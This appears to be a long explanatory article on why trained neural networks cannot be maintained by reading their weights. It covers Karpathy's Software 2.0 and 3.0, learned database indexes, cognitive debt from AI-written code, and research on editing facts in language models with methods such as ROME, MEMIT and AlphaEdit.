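# Trained neural networks as software that no one can maintain by reading it, and what they imply for AI-written code

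## What is the difference between reading code and reading weights?

A trained neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Such networks recognise speech, translate text and, increasingly, write other software. An ordinary program contains instructions in a programming language, while a network contains numbers called weights, often billions of them, and a single weight usually doesn't represent a condition or a step. Engineers therefore fix ordinary software by finding the faulty line and rewriting it, but mostly correct a network by retraining it and then checking what it does. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the name "Software 2.0" for programs that consist of weights.

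Neural networks now write large amounts of ordinary source code, which people could read but often do not. People may therefore fail to understand a program either because reading it does not explain what it does, as with a network's weights, or because no one has read it.

### Source code and binaries

Programmers write source code, which anyone who knows the programming language can read. A processor cannot run source code, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions.

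The French income tax program gives an idea of how the size of source code compares with the size of what compilers produce from it. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes how the tax authority writes its rules in M, a language it designed for the purpose in 1990. The rules run to about 90,000 lines. One compiler turns them into 535,000 lines of C, and a second turns the C into a 7-megabyte binary.

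One of the rules concerns two boxes on the tax form, "single" and "married". A box has the value 1 if ticked and 0 if not, and the rule raises an error when the two values add up to more than 1. Someone who has never programmed can follow that. In the binary, the same rule is a few instructions that load two numbers, add them and compare the result, and the names are gone. Specialists can read binaries, slowly, but maintainers seldom need to, because they change the source and compile it again. Early programmers distrusted compilers and checked the translations themselves, as Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona (2024) recall in *The Role of Code Proficiency in the Era of Generative AI*. Programmers came to trust compilers by using them, and with good reason, since people know in detail how a compiler turns source into a binary.

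### Weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a threshold function. A common choice gives zero when the total falls below the threshold and the excess when it lies above:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable number that sets the threshold. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer.

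A person can read the numbers in a very small network and see what they do. For example, a single unit might have two inputs, one that is 1 for a married taxpayer and one that is 1 for a taxpayer with foreign income. If both weights are 1 and b is −1, the unit gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes "married and has foreign income".

In practice nobody picks the numbers. As Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, put it, developers no longer specify the program in code, and a training procedure derives it from large sets of data. Suppose that a network has only one weight and estimates tax as that weight times income. The weight starts at 0.20. The first training example is a taxpayer who earned 50,000 and owed 12,000. The network gives 10,000, which is too low, so the procedure raises the weight slightly, to 0.21, which would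 give 10,500. Then it goes on to the next example. With many weights the procedure uses calculus to work out how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and it shifts all of them at once by a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

E is the error and η is the step size. After enough rounds over enough examples, the errors are small and the resulting weights are the program, although nobody wrote a rule about married couples at any stage.

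### What maintainers do

Software needs changing for as long as people use it. The University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* lists the traditional purposes as correcting errors, adapting a program to new circumstances, adding or refining functions, and preventing future problems. In the textbook figures, corrections make up only 21 percent of the work and enhancements half, though the overview warns that they date from the early 1980s. IEEE's *Software maintenance* puts maintenance at 60 to 80 percent of a system's lifetime cost.

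Handbooks tend to copy such percentages from one another, and counts of actual code are better evidence. Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona give such counts for open-source projects. The image editor GIMP had just over a million lines in 2024. Over its history, contributors had added 2.7 million lines and removed 1.7 million, and about 40 percent of the remaining lines dated from 2018 or later.

Each such change involves four steps: find the cause (or the place where a new function belongs), change it, predict the side effects, and check the result. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) uses much the same sequence, except that the programmer works out which other parts of the code a change will affect before making it, which is prudent. Programmers traditionally find the cause and predict the side effects by reading the code (maintenance by inspection). They can check the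 result without reading the code, by running the program on chosen inputs and looking only at the outputs (behavioural testing), so this step works even on unreadable programs.

### One wrong rule, in code and in weights

Suppose that a country lets single taxpayers earn 10,000 abroad tax-free and married couples 20,000, and that its tax program contains these lines:

```
if married and foreign_income > 0:
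    allowance = 10000
```

When a couple complains, an engineer runs their tax return through the program one line at a time, sees the allowance come out at 10,000, reads the condition above it and changes the number. She then finds and reads every other line that uses the allowance to check whether the change breaks any of them. Finally, she runs old returns through the program to check that the results change only for married couples with foreign income. In a large program this may take days, but she always knows what she is looking for.

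In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) examined OpenTaxSolver, a free program for US tax returns whose federal part had 6,017 lines for the tax year 2020. Married people who filed separately that year could not claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. The researchers generated pairs of fictitious taxpayers, all married and filing separately, who were identical except that one in each pair claimed the credit. Since neither was eligible, both should have had the same result, but the results differed in about 16,400 of 19,900 pairs.

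The researchers then recorded which parts of the program ran in each test. The failed tests differed from the passing ones in how often a loop at line 93 ran and in whether line 2156 produced a refund. The bug was a missing condition, so no line contained it, and these two lines were only places to start reading. But a programmer who started there would be reading text about refunds and credits, and could add the condition.

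The following year, Congress opened the credit to married people who file separately, and the 2021 edition passed every test of the rule although nobody had repaired it. Nobody could tell from the outputs alone whether the program had the right rule or no rule at all.

Engineers could also train a network on past returns to do the same job. It would be an odd choice, since tax law is already a set of written rules, and Devanbu and colleagues expect conventional programming to stay cheaper for tasks that people can easily specify. The example is still useful because it expresses one rule as both code and weights. OpenTaxSolver had 110 input fields for 2020. A network with 110 inputs, two layers of 1,000 units and a single output has about 1.1 million weights, which is tiny by present standards.

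When the couple complains again, the engineer can step through this program too and see every multiplication, but none of them is a mistake. The "married" input goes to all 1,000 units of the first layer, which also take in everything else on the form, such as wages, age and dividends. Training could have set one unit aside for "married and has foreign income", like the unit with three numbers above, but nothing in the procedure requires it. The effect of that combination is more likely spread over hundreds of units that also help determine a single pensioner's tax. The engineer has no line to change, and if she altered some of the weights by hand, she would probably change the pensioner's tax too.

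The weights may also be the wrong place to look. The old returns used for training may already have contained the error, or may have included too few couples with foreign income. Devanbu and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether a fault in such a system comes from the model or its data. So she collects correct returns for couples of this kind, trains the network further, and runs it on many other returns to see what has changed. In a sense she still goes through the four steps of maintenance, but she guesses at the cause, the training procedure makes the change, and she observes the side effects afterward instead of predicting them.

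### Symbolic and trained artifacts

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes symbolic artifacts from trained ones, where an artifact is any lasting object that software produces or uses. Symbolic artifacts specify behaviour through explicit logic, and people can work out that behaviour by inspecting them or can regenerate them from their source. Trained artifacts hold their behaviour in weights, and people can't work it out by inspection alone.

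Their definition of symbolic artifacts covers logic written by machines as well as by people. Code from an AI system is therefore symbolic, like the French tax rules, however strange the process that produced it. They also count prompt templates, prepared instructions that developers send to a language model, as symbolic. That seems doubtful because, although anyone can read a prompt, its effect depends on the weights of the model that receives it.

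Weights are also harder to reproduce exactly than compiled code. A compiler given the same source in the same environment should produce the same binary, bit for bit. Two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, because tiny differences in the order and rounding of the arithmetic add up over millions of steps. Even if our engineer had worked out what the 48,213th weight of her tax network contributes, she could not expect that explanation to hold after retraining the network from scratch.

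They are too generous to traditional software when they say that it fails loudly, with error messages and crashes, while AI systems fail silently. OpenTaxSolver gave married taxpayers the wrong result without any error message, and it took outside researchers with a testing tool to notice. Since silent faults occur in both kinds of program, the advantage of code is what an engineer can do once somebody has noticed one.

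### Three things that "nobody understands it" can mean

People say that nobody understands weights, AI-written code or forty-year-old government systems. The complaint means something different in each case and has a different remedy.

A programmer can read source code and work out what it will do. Anyone can print the weights of a large neural network, but no known method lets a person work out what the network will do by reading them, even with another month to study the printout. Weights are unreadable in this sense only with present methods, and interpretability researchers are trying to change that.

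AI-written code can be read, but often nobody has read it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other informal sources in which software practitioners discuss the problem. The practitioners describe developers who accept AI-generated solutions without understanding them. The code works and the tests pass, so the gap shows only when somebody has to change or explain the code. The researchers searched specifically for accounts of this problem and chose not to count how often each theme came up, so the review cannot show how common the practice is. Programmers have always used libraries and copied fragments that they did not fully understand, and no team needs a member who knows everything, as long as somebody knows each part. The researchers think AI has changed the scale and speed at which this happens. Someone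 can still close the gap by reading the code, though that may take more hours than anyone wants to spend.

People can often read what an old system's code does but no longer know why it does it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Information Technology* (2025) identifies eleven of the most critical old systems in the federal government. Eight of them use old languages such as COBOL, according to the report, and the staff who know how to maintain such systems have often retired.

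The French tax program shows that a system can become hard to maintain when people forget how it works, even if its source code still exists. By 1995 the tax authority no longer had the expertise to extend its own language, M, so it put new logic into separate C code, which grew to 35,000 lines. When Merigoux and colleagues set out to replace the old compiler, they needed more than a year to work out what M's operations meant. They began by testing guesses against the public online tax simulator, and eventually the authority let them read the compiler's source in its offices. One rule they recovered rounds numbers by adding 0.50005 instead of the usual 0.5, and the reason for the extra 0.00005 can't be learned from the code alone.

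A team can forget how its own code works within weeks. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team in her entrepreneurship course that came to a halt in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but it turned out that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. This is only one anecdote, but Storey uses it to distinguish understanding that a team has lost from reasons that nobody wrote down. A team can rebuild lost understanding through walkthroughs and discussion if it has some record of the reasons. Without a record, she warns, recovering the reasons later can be difficult and sometimes impossible.

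A program can be unreadable, have a design that no one can explain, or both. The engineers who trained a network may remember exactly which data they chose and why, and still be unable to read the result. AI-written code can have nearly the opposite problem. Every line is legible, but if no person chose the design, there may never have been anyone who knew the reason for it.

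## What did the "Software 2.0" argument claim, and how far has it come true?

Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* argued that neural networks were starting to replace programs people had written by hand, and would keep doing so wherever a task was hard to program but easy to check. Karpathy saw this as a change in how people make software, and thought it was being missed by the many engineers who treated networks as one more tool for sorting data into categories.

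### The argument

Karpathy pictures all possible programs as points in a space. A programmer picks out one point by writing each line of code. The developer of a network instead sets a goal, such as matching a collection of example inputs and outputs or winning at Go, and chooses an architecture, the arrangement of units and layers. The architecture limits which programs the weights can produce, and training searches those for one that meets the goal. The search is feasible because changing the weights by tiny amounts usually makes the results only slightly better or worse, whereas changing one character of ordinary code can break the whole program.

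Karpathy compares training a neural network to compiling a program. The dataset and architecture are the source code, and the trained network is the binary. On this view, nobody needs to read the weights, just as maintainers seldom read binaries, and most of the programming consists of collecting, cleaning and labelling examples. He expected teams to split into people who edit datasets and a few conventional programmers who maintain the training code and tools.

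Debugging then works as it did for the tax network. When a network fails in some rare case, developers add more labelled examples of that case and train it again. Karpathy wanted better tools for this work, such as an editor that shows developers which images are probably mislabelled, based on how much the network's answers differ from the labels.

A compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, so the binary does whatever the source prescribes. Training offers no such guarantee, because a dataset specifies the right answers only for the examples in it. Training determines how the network handles all other cases, in ways that no one chose. In the tax example, a network could give a couple with foreign income the wrong allowance even if every return in its training data was correct. A Software 2.0 programmer can therefore read the entire dataset and still not know what the program will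 do.

Karpathy's main argument for Software 2.0 is that for many real problems, it is much easier to collect examples of the right behaviour than to write the program. For example, anyone can label a photograph of a cat, but it is very hard to write rules that find cats in a grid of pixels. He thought networks were better than any code people could write for images, video, sound and speech.

His other reasons are practical. A typical network consists almost entirely of multiplications and thresholds, so engineers can design chips specially for it. It needs the same amount of computation and memory for every input and almost never gets stuck in an endless loop. A developer can double its speed by removing half of its channels (parallel groups of units) and retraining it, with slightly worse results. Developers can also connect two separately trained networks and train them further as one,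 so that each adapts to the other.

Some of these conveniences make the software harder to maintain by reading it. "Slightly worse" describes average performance, so the developer has to test the network to find which inputs now fail. Programmers divide ordinary software into modules with agreed boundaries partly so that they can change one module without studying the others, and joint training removes that protection.

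Karpathy concedes that it is very hard to tell how a large network works. In many areas, he writes, people will have to choose between a 90 percent accurate model they understand and a 99 percent accurate one they don't. The percentages are illustrative, and critics dispute that people usually face such a choice. Karpathy also warns that networks can fail silently, for example by absorbing biases from their training data, and that people can design inputs, called adversarial examples, to make a network go wrong.

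Karpathy says less about how hard it is to get the examples. Ratner, Hancock and Ré (2019), in *The Role of Massively Multi-Task and Weak Supervision in Software 2.0*, agree that many organisations were moving to learned software, but they found that labelled data had become the main bottleneck and that it lost value whenever the task changed. Their system, Snorkel, lets experts write short rules that label examples automatically, so people are again writing rules, this time to produce the data that was supposed to replace them. The labels are noisy, so a statistical model weighs the rules against one another before training starts. In their running example, a company uses an old fraud detector, made of complex linguistic rules, as one source of labels for a new network. The researchers were promoting their own tool, which gave them a reason to stress the bottleneck.

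### Where networks replaced code

Karpathy was right about perception and language, though some of what he described had already happened. According to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), speech recognition worked poorly until Google Brain, Google's AI group, rebuilt it with machine learning and brought its accuracy on Android phones close to that of human transcribers. Google also moved all of its Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day, to a neural network in 2016, according to Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*.

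People often illustrate the change with Google's translation system, which reportedly shrank from about 500,000 lines of code to 500. The figure comes from a newsletter, Clark (2017), *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI*, which got it from someone who had attended a talk by Google's Jeff Dean. Ré, in a set of lecture slides titled *Theory & Systems for Weak Supervision*, cites the newsletter and presents the figure as "1000x Productivity". The numbers may well be right, but they make the new system look smaller than it is. The 500 lines leave out the weights, which hold nearly everything the system has learned about translating. Clark also points out that the new system probably relies on some of the billions of lines in Google's supporting infrastructure. And the old system was already statistical, so Google did not simply replace human rules with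 learned ones.

Karpathy saw the same replacement at Tesla, where he was director of AI. In a 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he recalls that Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, began with a lot of C++ code and a few networks that recognised things in images. As the networks improved, he says, Tesla gave them more of the code's jobs, such as combining the views from several cameras and successive moments into a single picture of the surroundings. It then deleted the code that had done those jobs.

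Tesla later claimed that a single network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ for driving on city streets, according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Highway driving followed at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

This is strong evidence that networks can take over a large body of code, even though the line count is Tesla's own, but it is much weaker evidence that the result drives well. Fortune cites a tracking site's figures, in which the newer software drove about 40 miles in cities between critical interventions by the driver, up from 21. Both versions already used the network in cities, so we can't use the improvement to compare the network with the C++ it replaced.

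### The database example

One of Karpathy's examples came from outside AI, and it makes a harder test because the existing code worked very well. A database index finds the place where a record is stored. The usual kind, the B-tree, keeps the keys (customer numbers, say) in order and narrows down the range at each branch until it reaches the right one. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, pointed out that a model could learn to predict the place instead. For N records in order,

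position ≈ N · F(key)

where F(key) is the share of keys that are no larger than the one the user wants. If a table holds a million customers and 30 percent of them have numbers up to 52,000, customer 52,000 should be near position 300,000. The model estimates F, and a short search around the predicted position corrects its error. Their early results were up to 70 percent faster than B-trees and used about a tenth of the memory, and they proposed that models could replace all existing index structures.

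*Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, including Kraska, 2020) compared three learned indexes with well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets and found that the learned ones could be faster. But the conditions were favourable, because all the data sat in memory and did not change during the test. Working databases constantly add records and have to save them to disk.

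*A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* (Vashisth and Kemme, 2026) reports that learned indexes "are not yet used in production systems", nearly a decade after they were first proposed. RocksDB is a storage program that companies such as Meta and Netflix use. It collects new records in a small table in memory, writes the table to disk when it is full, and starts an empty one. Vashisth and Kemme gave this table a learned index. With a gigabyte of memory, the table took in records up to three times as fast as it did with the standard index. With 64 megabytes, a typical size, it filled about every 0.4 seconds, long before the index had adapted to the data, and the advantage disappeared.

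Vashisth and Kemme then found a way to carry the learned structure from one table to the next. With this and a second learned index for the files on disk, their system was up to 1.5 times faster at writing and 2.1 times faster at reading than earlier research systems with learned indexes. So the idea may still reach ordinary databases.

If learned indexes do become widely used, they probably won't be neural networks. Amato, Lo Bosco and Giancarlo (2022), in *On the Suitability of Neural Networks as Building Blocks*, found no reported use of neural networks in learned indexes, presumably setting aside the original experiments. The successful designs stack simple models such as straight lines, as *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?* (2024) describes. A straight line is defined by two numbers, and one leading design guarantees a maximum error for each line. An engineer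 can check such a line by hand, so this design is a poor example of a program nobody can read.

The essay's general rule has held up better than its example. Karpathy predicted that networks would spread where results are easy to evaluate and the algorithm is hard to design. Finding a record in a sorted list meets only the first condition, because computer scientists had designed excellent algorithms for it decades earlier.

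### What stayed code

Neural networks have not replaced most of the software that people could already write well. In *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering*, a reply to the 2025 talk, the data science manager Trencseni (2025) lists the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, Microsoft Word and big-budget games as programs that still run on hand-written logic. He gives prominent examples but no count. He also relays an engineer's argument that networks spread only where data are plentiful and nobody can write an exact specification. Payroll and bookkeeping fail the second condition because people can state the rules. They also need exact results, since a ledger that is right 99 percent of the time is useless.

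The essay described Google as the company furthest ahead in rewriting large parts of itself as Software 2.0. Seven years later, *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024) still described the struggle to keep a Google repository with billions of lines of code up to date.

Sheldrake and Scheffler (2026), in *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0*, treat Software 2.0 as a failed prediction that weights would completely replace explicit logic. That is unfair, because the essay's prediction covered only a large portion of problems and left a role for conventional programmers. But its slogan, that AI was "eating software", did encourage the stronger reading.

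### Software 3.0

In the 2025 talk, Karpathy added a third category, Software 3.0, which consists of the prompts people write for large language models. Earlier networks each did one fixed job, such as classifying images. A large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text, can do many jobs, and the user selects one by describing it in a prompt.

He illustrates the three categories with the task of deciding whether a text is favourable. In Software 1.0, a programmer writes rules, perhaps counting words like "excellent" and "broken". In Software 2.0, a developer collects labelled reviews and trains a network on them. In Software 3.0, someone asks a language model to classify the text and includes a few examples in the request. The last method needs hardly any labelled data, so it removes much of the bottleneck that Ratner and colleagues described. It can also replace specialised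 networks. In 2025 Google announced that text translation in its Translate app now used Gemini, its general-purpose language model.

Karpathy told his audience to become fluent in all three kinds of software, and by Trencseni's account he later explained online that they are categories that will coexist, although the version numbers suggest that each replaces the one before. Code is exact and needs little computing power, and a programmer can check it line by line. A specialised network suits a narrow task with plenty of examples, while a prompt takes minutes to write but may have unpredictable effects. Products therefore combine them. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, says modern software includes source code, weights, prompts and the systems for testing them.

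Such a mixture can contain a great deal of conventional code. Sheldrake and Scheffler report that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, wraps a language model in more than 519,000 lines of TypeScript, a conventional programming language. That is about the size of the translation system that Google's network was supposed to have made unnecessary. The code includes prompts in plain English that tell the model to "report outcomes faithfully" and to avoid introducing security vulnerabilities. Sheldrake and Scheffler, who are promoting a programming language of their own, regard this as pleading with a machine.

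This mixture is mainly used to write more Software 1.0. Google, too, now uses generative AI to update its old code. Karpathy says he accepts only small changes from such tools in serious work, because he still has to make sure the code is correct and secure. He is less strict when he programs for fun. He cannot program in Swift, but he used a language model to build a simple iPhone app in it and had the app running on his phone the same day.

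## Why can engineers not fix a network by editing its weights?

Changing a weight is easy, but a change that corrects one answer usually alters others, as in the tax network, and in a large network nobody can work out beforehand which ones. Researchers' methods for editing single facts in language models work fairly well for one edit and much less well for a thousand.

### A network with two units

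Take a network with two inputs and two units:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂)

Here relu is the threshold function from the tax example, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (3, 1), the first unit gives 4 and the second gives 2, so the network's answer is 6. Suppose the right answer is 5. An engineer can get it by halving the second unit's output weight, which multiplies the unit's result before the network adds the two results. She could also cut the first unit's output weight to 0.75.

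| Input | Original | Second unit's weight halved | First unit's weight cut to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| (5, 1) | 10 | 8 | 8.5 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Both edits fix (3, 1), but they also change the answer for (5, 1), which no one had reported as wrong. Halving the second unit's output weight changes the answer for every input that activates the unit. It doesn't change the answer for (1, 3), because the second unit outputs zero there.

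In this network, the engineer can predict all the side effects of a change. Halving the second weight lowers the answer by half of x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and leaves it unchanged otherwise. She can't predict the side effects in the much larger tax network, where any change in the first layer also passes through the second.

### Overlapping features

Edits do more harm when a unit responds to more than one kind of input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that units in large language models rarely seem to match a single clean feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this is a city name". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of program code and proper names.

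The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' activity, and it can represent more features than it has units because the directions overlap. The features seldom interfere with each other because most are absent from any one input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* includes a small network that has to represent five features in two dimensions. If five directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. If an engineer changes how strongly the next layer responds to one feature, the layer's response to each of the two neighbouring features shifts by 31 percent as much, and its response to each of the other two shifts by 81 percent as much in the opposite direction.

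According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), how far this picture holds for large trained networks is still partly an open question. If it does hold, it makes repairs harder, because the faults that survive ordinary testing are often in rare cases, and *From Approximation to Emergence* names rare features as the natural candidates for superposition.

### Editing a single fact

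The most direct attempts at repair are "locate-then-edit" methods, which look for the weights that store a fact and rewrite them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes a method for finding where a language model holds a fact. The method gives the model the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", and records the activity in every layer. It then adds random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which tends to make the model lose the answer. It repeats the noisy run many times, restoring a different piece of the recorded activity each time, to see which piece brings "Seattle" back. In a test on 1,000 facts with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered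 the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity at a single place, in layer 15 at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules, which are small two-layer networks inside each layer.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of such a module, W, as a lookup table. The pattern of activity that the name "Space Needle" produces is the key, k\*. Multiplying it by W gives a value, another list of numbers, from which later layers get "Seattle". To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix to

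Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Λ is a column of numbers proportional to the difference between the value the engineers want and the current value. (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a row, so the product of the two is a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change to a whole matrix. C records which patterns of activity are common, as estimated from Wikipedia text, and using its inverse reduces the change's effect on those patterns. The new matrix maps the key k\* exactly to v\*.

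For any other key k, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is zero only if k has no overlap with C⁻¹k\*. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1. The output for a second landmark whose key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.31 then shifts towards Paris by 31 percent as much as the Space Needle's does. ROME's method is far more sophisticated than halving a weight, but its edit still changes the outputs for other inputs, as in the two-unit network.

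ROME doesn't let an engineer read and correct the stored fact either. An optimisation procedure much like training searches for v\*, so she doesn't write it herself. A successful edit is also weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made, since Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could store it equally well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between locating facts in this way and editing them.

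ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J. The change to each layer's matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, R contains the errors that the current weights make on them, and C₀ represents the old keys. The resulting weights minimise the total squared error over the old and new facts together, so they may not get any single fact exactly right.

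The editing method MEMIT worked well on 10,000 corrections at once. GPT-J then gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time, and 89.7 percent when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0 percent to 26.6 percent. When the researchers instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 percent.

However, MEMIT made all its corrections in one batch, while maintainers get complaints one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to the same model one fact at a time. Scores on neighbouring facts declined continuously as the edits accumulated. The model also forgot some of the earlier edits, though just over a third as many as with ROME.

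### Four tests of an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by some or all of four tests, here with the Space Needle as the example:

- Reliability: the model answers "Paris" to the question used for the edit.
- Generalisation: it also answers "Paris" when someone rephrases the question.
- Locality: its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.
- Portability: it draws the consequences, for instance that the Space Needle is now in France.

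The last two are hard to satisfy together, because an edit should spread to some facts but not to their neighbours. When an athlete changes teams, the facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured these ripple effects for five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 percent of the related facts changed as they should have. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7 percent went from right to wrong. The damage tended to be greater for facts whose keys were close to the edited fact's key. The formula for ROME would suggest this, but the finding is only a correlation.

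### What happens after many edits

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It tests nine methods that change or add weights on six language models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, each with 7 to 14 billion weights. These models are small, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

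Many earlier studies fed the model the correct answer piece by piece and checked whether it predicted the next piece. This method makes editing look more successful than it is. Ren and colleagues let the models write their own answers and used another language model to judge those answers. Its verdicts matched people's in 96 percent of 250 sampled cases.

After a single edit to Llama-3.1-8B, the model produced the new answer 80 percent of the time with ROME and 79 percent with MEMIT, a measure called reliability. Portability, which measures whether the model can use the new fact rather than just repeat it, was only 9 percent for ROME and 13 percent for MEMIT. When the researchers made the edits in sequence, ROME's reliability fell to 43 percent after 20 edits and 2 percent after 50. MEMIT's was still 71 percent after 500 edits but fell to zero after 1,000, so a maintenance team that tested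 the model after 500 edits would have had little warning of the failure.

These are the scores, in percent, after the full sequence of more than 1,000 edits:

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 35.5 |
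| Retrieval | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 | 55.6 |

The unedited model scores only 14.3 on locality because this version of the test counts correct answers to unrelated questions, and the model gets most of those questions wrong. A stricter check counted how many of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed exactly the same. AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts which changes an edit may make, had preserved 1.3 percent of them after the full sequence of edits.

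The retrieval method, SCR, leaves the weights unchanged. It keeps the new facts as ordinary text, looks up the relevant ones for each question and puts them in the prompt. It had the best average in every comparison, although it didn't win every test. For single edits on the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, for example, ROME's reliability was 68 percent and SCR's was 49. SCR also takes longer to answer, about 1.7 seconds compared with 0.8 for AlphaEdit, but adding a fact takes practically no time, while AlphaEdit needs about 14 seconds. Its corrections are also easier to maintain, because each is a sentence that anyone can read, change or delete. However, the old fact remains in the weights, and SCR left only 46 percent of the unrelated answers exactly the same.

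Editing can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Ren and colleagues gave mathematics tests to a DeepSeek model trained to reason step by step. It averaged 53.5 percent before any edits, 50.7 percent after ten ROME edits, and zero after a hundred. With AlphaEdit, it still scored 53.1 percent after a hundred edits.

Reasoning can also undo an edit. The researchers edited the model's weights to make it name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is the son of Oedipus. The model's response began with "Dagobert?", immediately questioned that name, and after some reasoning settled on Clovis I, the Frankish king. The edit had changed the first words of the response, but the conclusion came from the rest of the weights.

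### Why small edits can do large damage

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They recorded the activity in a layer for many inputs and worked out the directions along which it varies, from the most to the least. For n inputs, the number σₖ (a singular value) measures the variation along direction k, and the typical size of the activity in that direction is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the activity by cₖ in that direction, the shift relative to its normal size is

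Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, σₖ ranges from 302.6 down to 0.00000755. With illustrative values of n = 10,000 inputs and a shift of 0.001, Rₖ in the direction with the most variation is 100 × 0.001 / 302.6, or about 0.0003, so the shift is negligible. In the direction with the least variation, the same shift is about 13,000 times the normal activity. The researchers used 100,000 inputs, which would make both results about three times as large. Later layers could pass such distortions on, and further edits could add to them.

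The researchers don't claim that these fragile directions carry meaning or that edits concentrate their changes there. A huge relative change in a direction the model hardly uses may be harmless.

Ren and colleagues' own measurements give reason for caution about their theory. After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Rₖ was above 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in layer 10, yet the model still worked. With MEND, which uses a second network to calculate the edits, Rₖ was above 1 in at most 14 directions in any layer they list, yet ten edits brought every score to zero. So we can't tell which methods are dangerous by counting distorted directions. As edits accumulated, larger distortions went with lower reliability for ROME and MEMIT, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96, but hardly at all for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, which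 seems right, because the evidence that models collapse is much stronger than the evidence for their explanation of it.

### Methods that limit the side effects

They also say their results are no reason to reject weight editing altogether, and newer methods hold up better. AlphaEdit puts the keys of facts that should not change into a matrix K₀ and allows only weight changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0. The edited weight matrix then gives exactly the same outputs as before for those keys.

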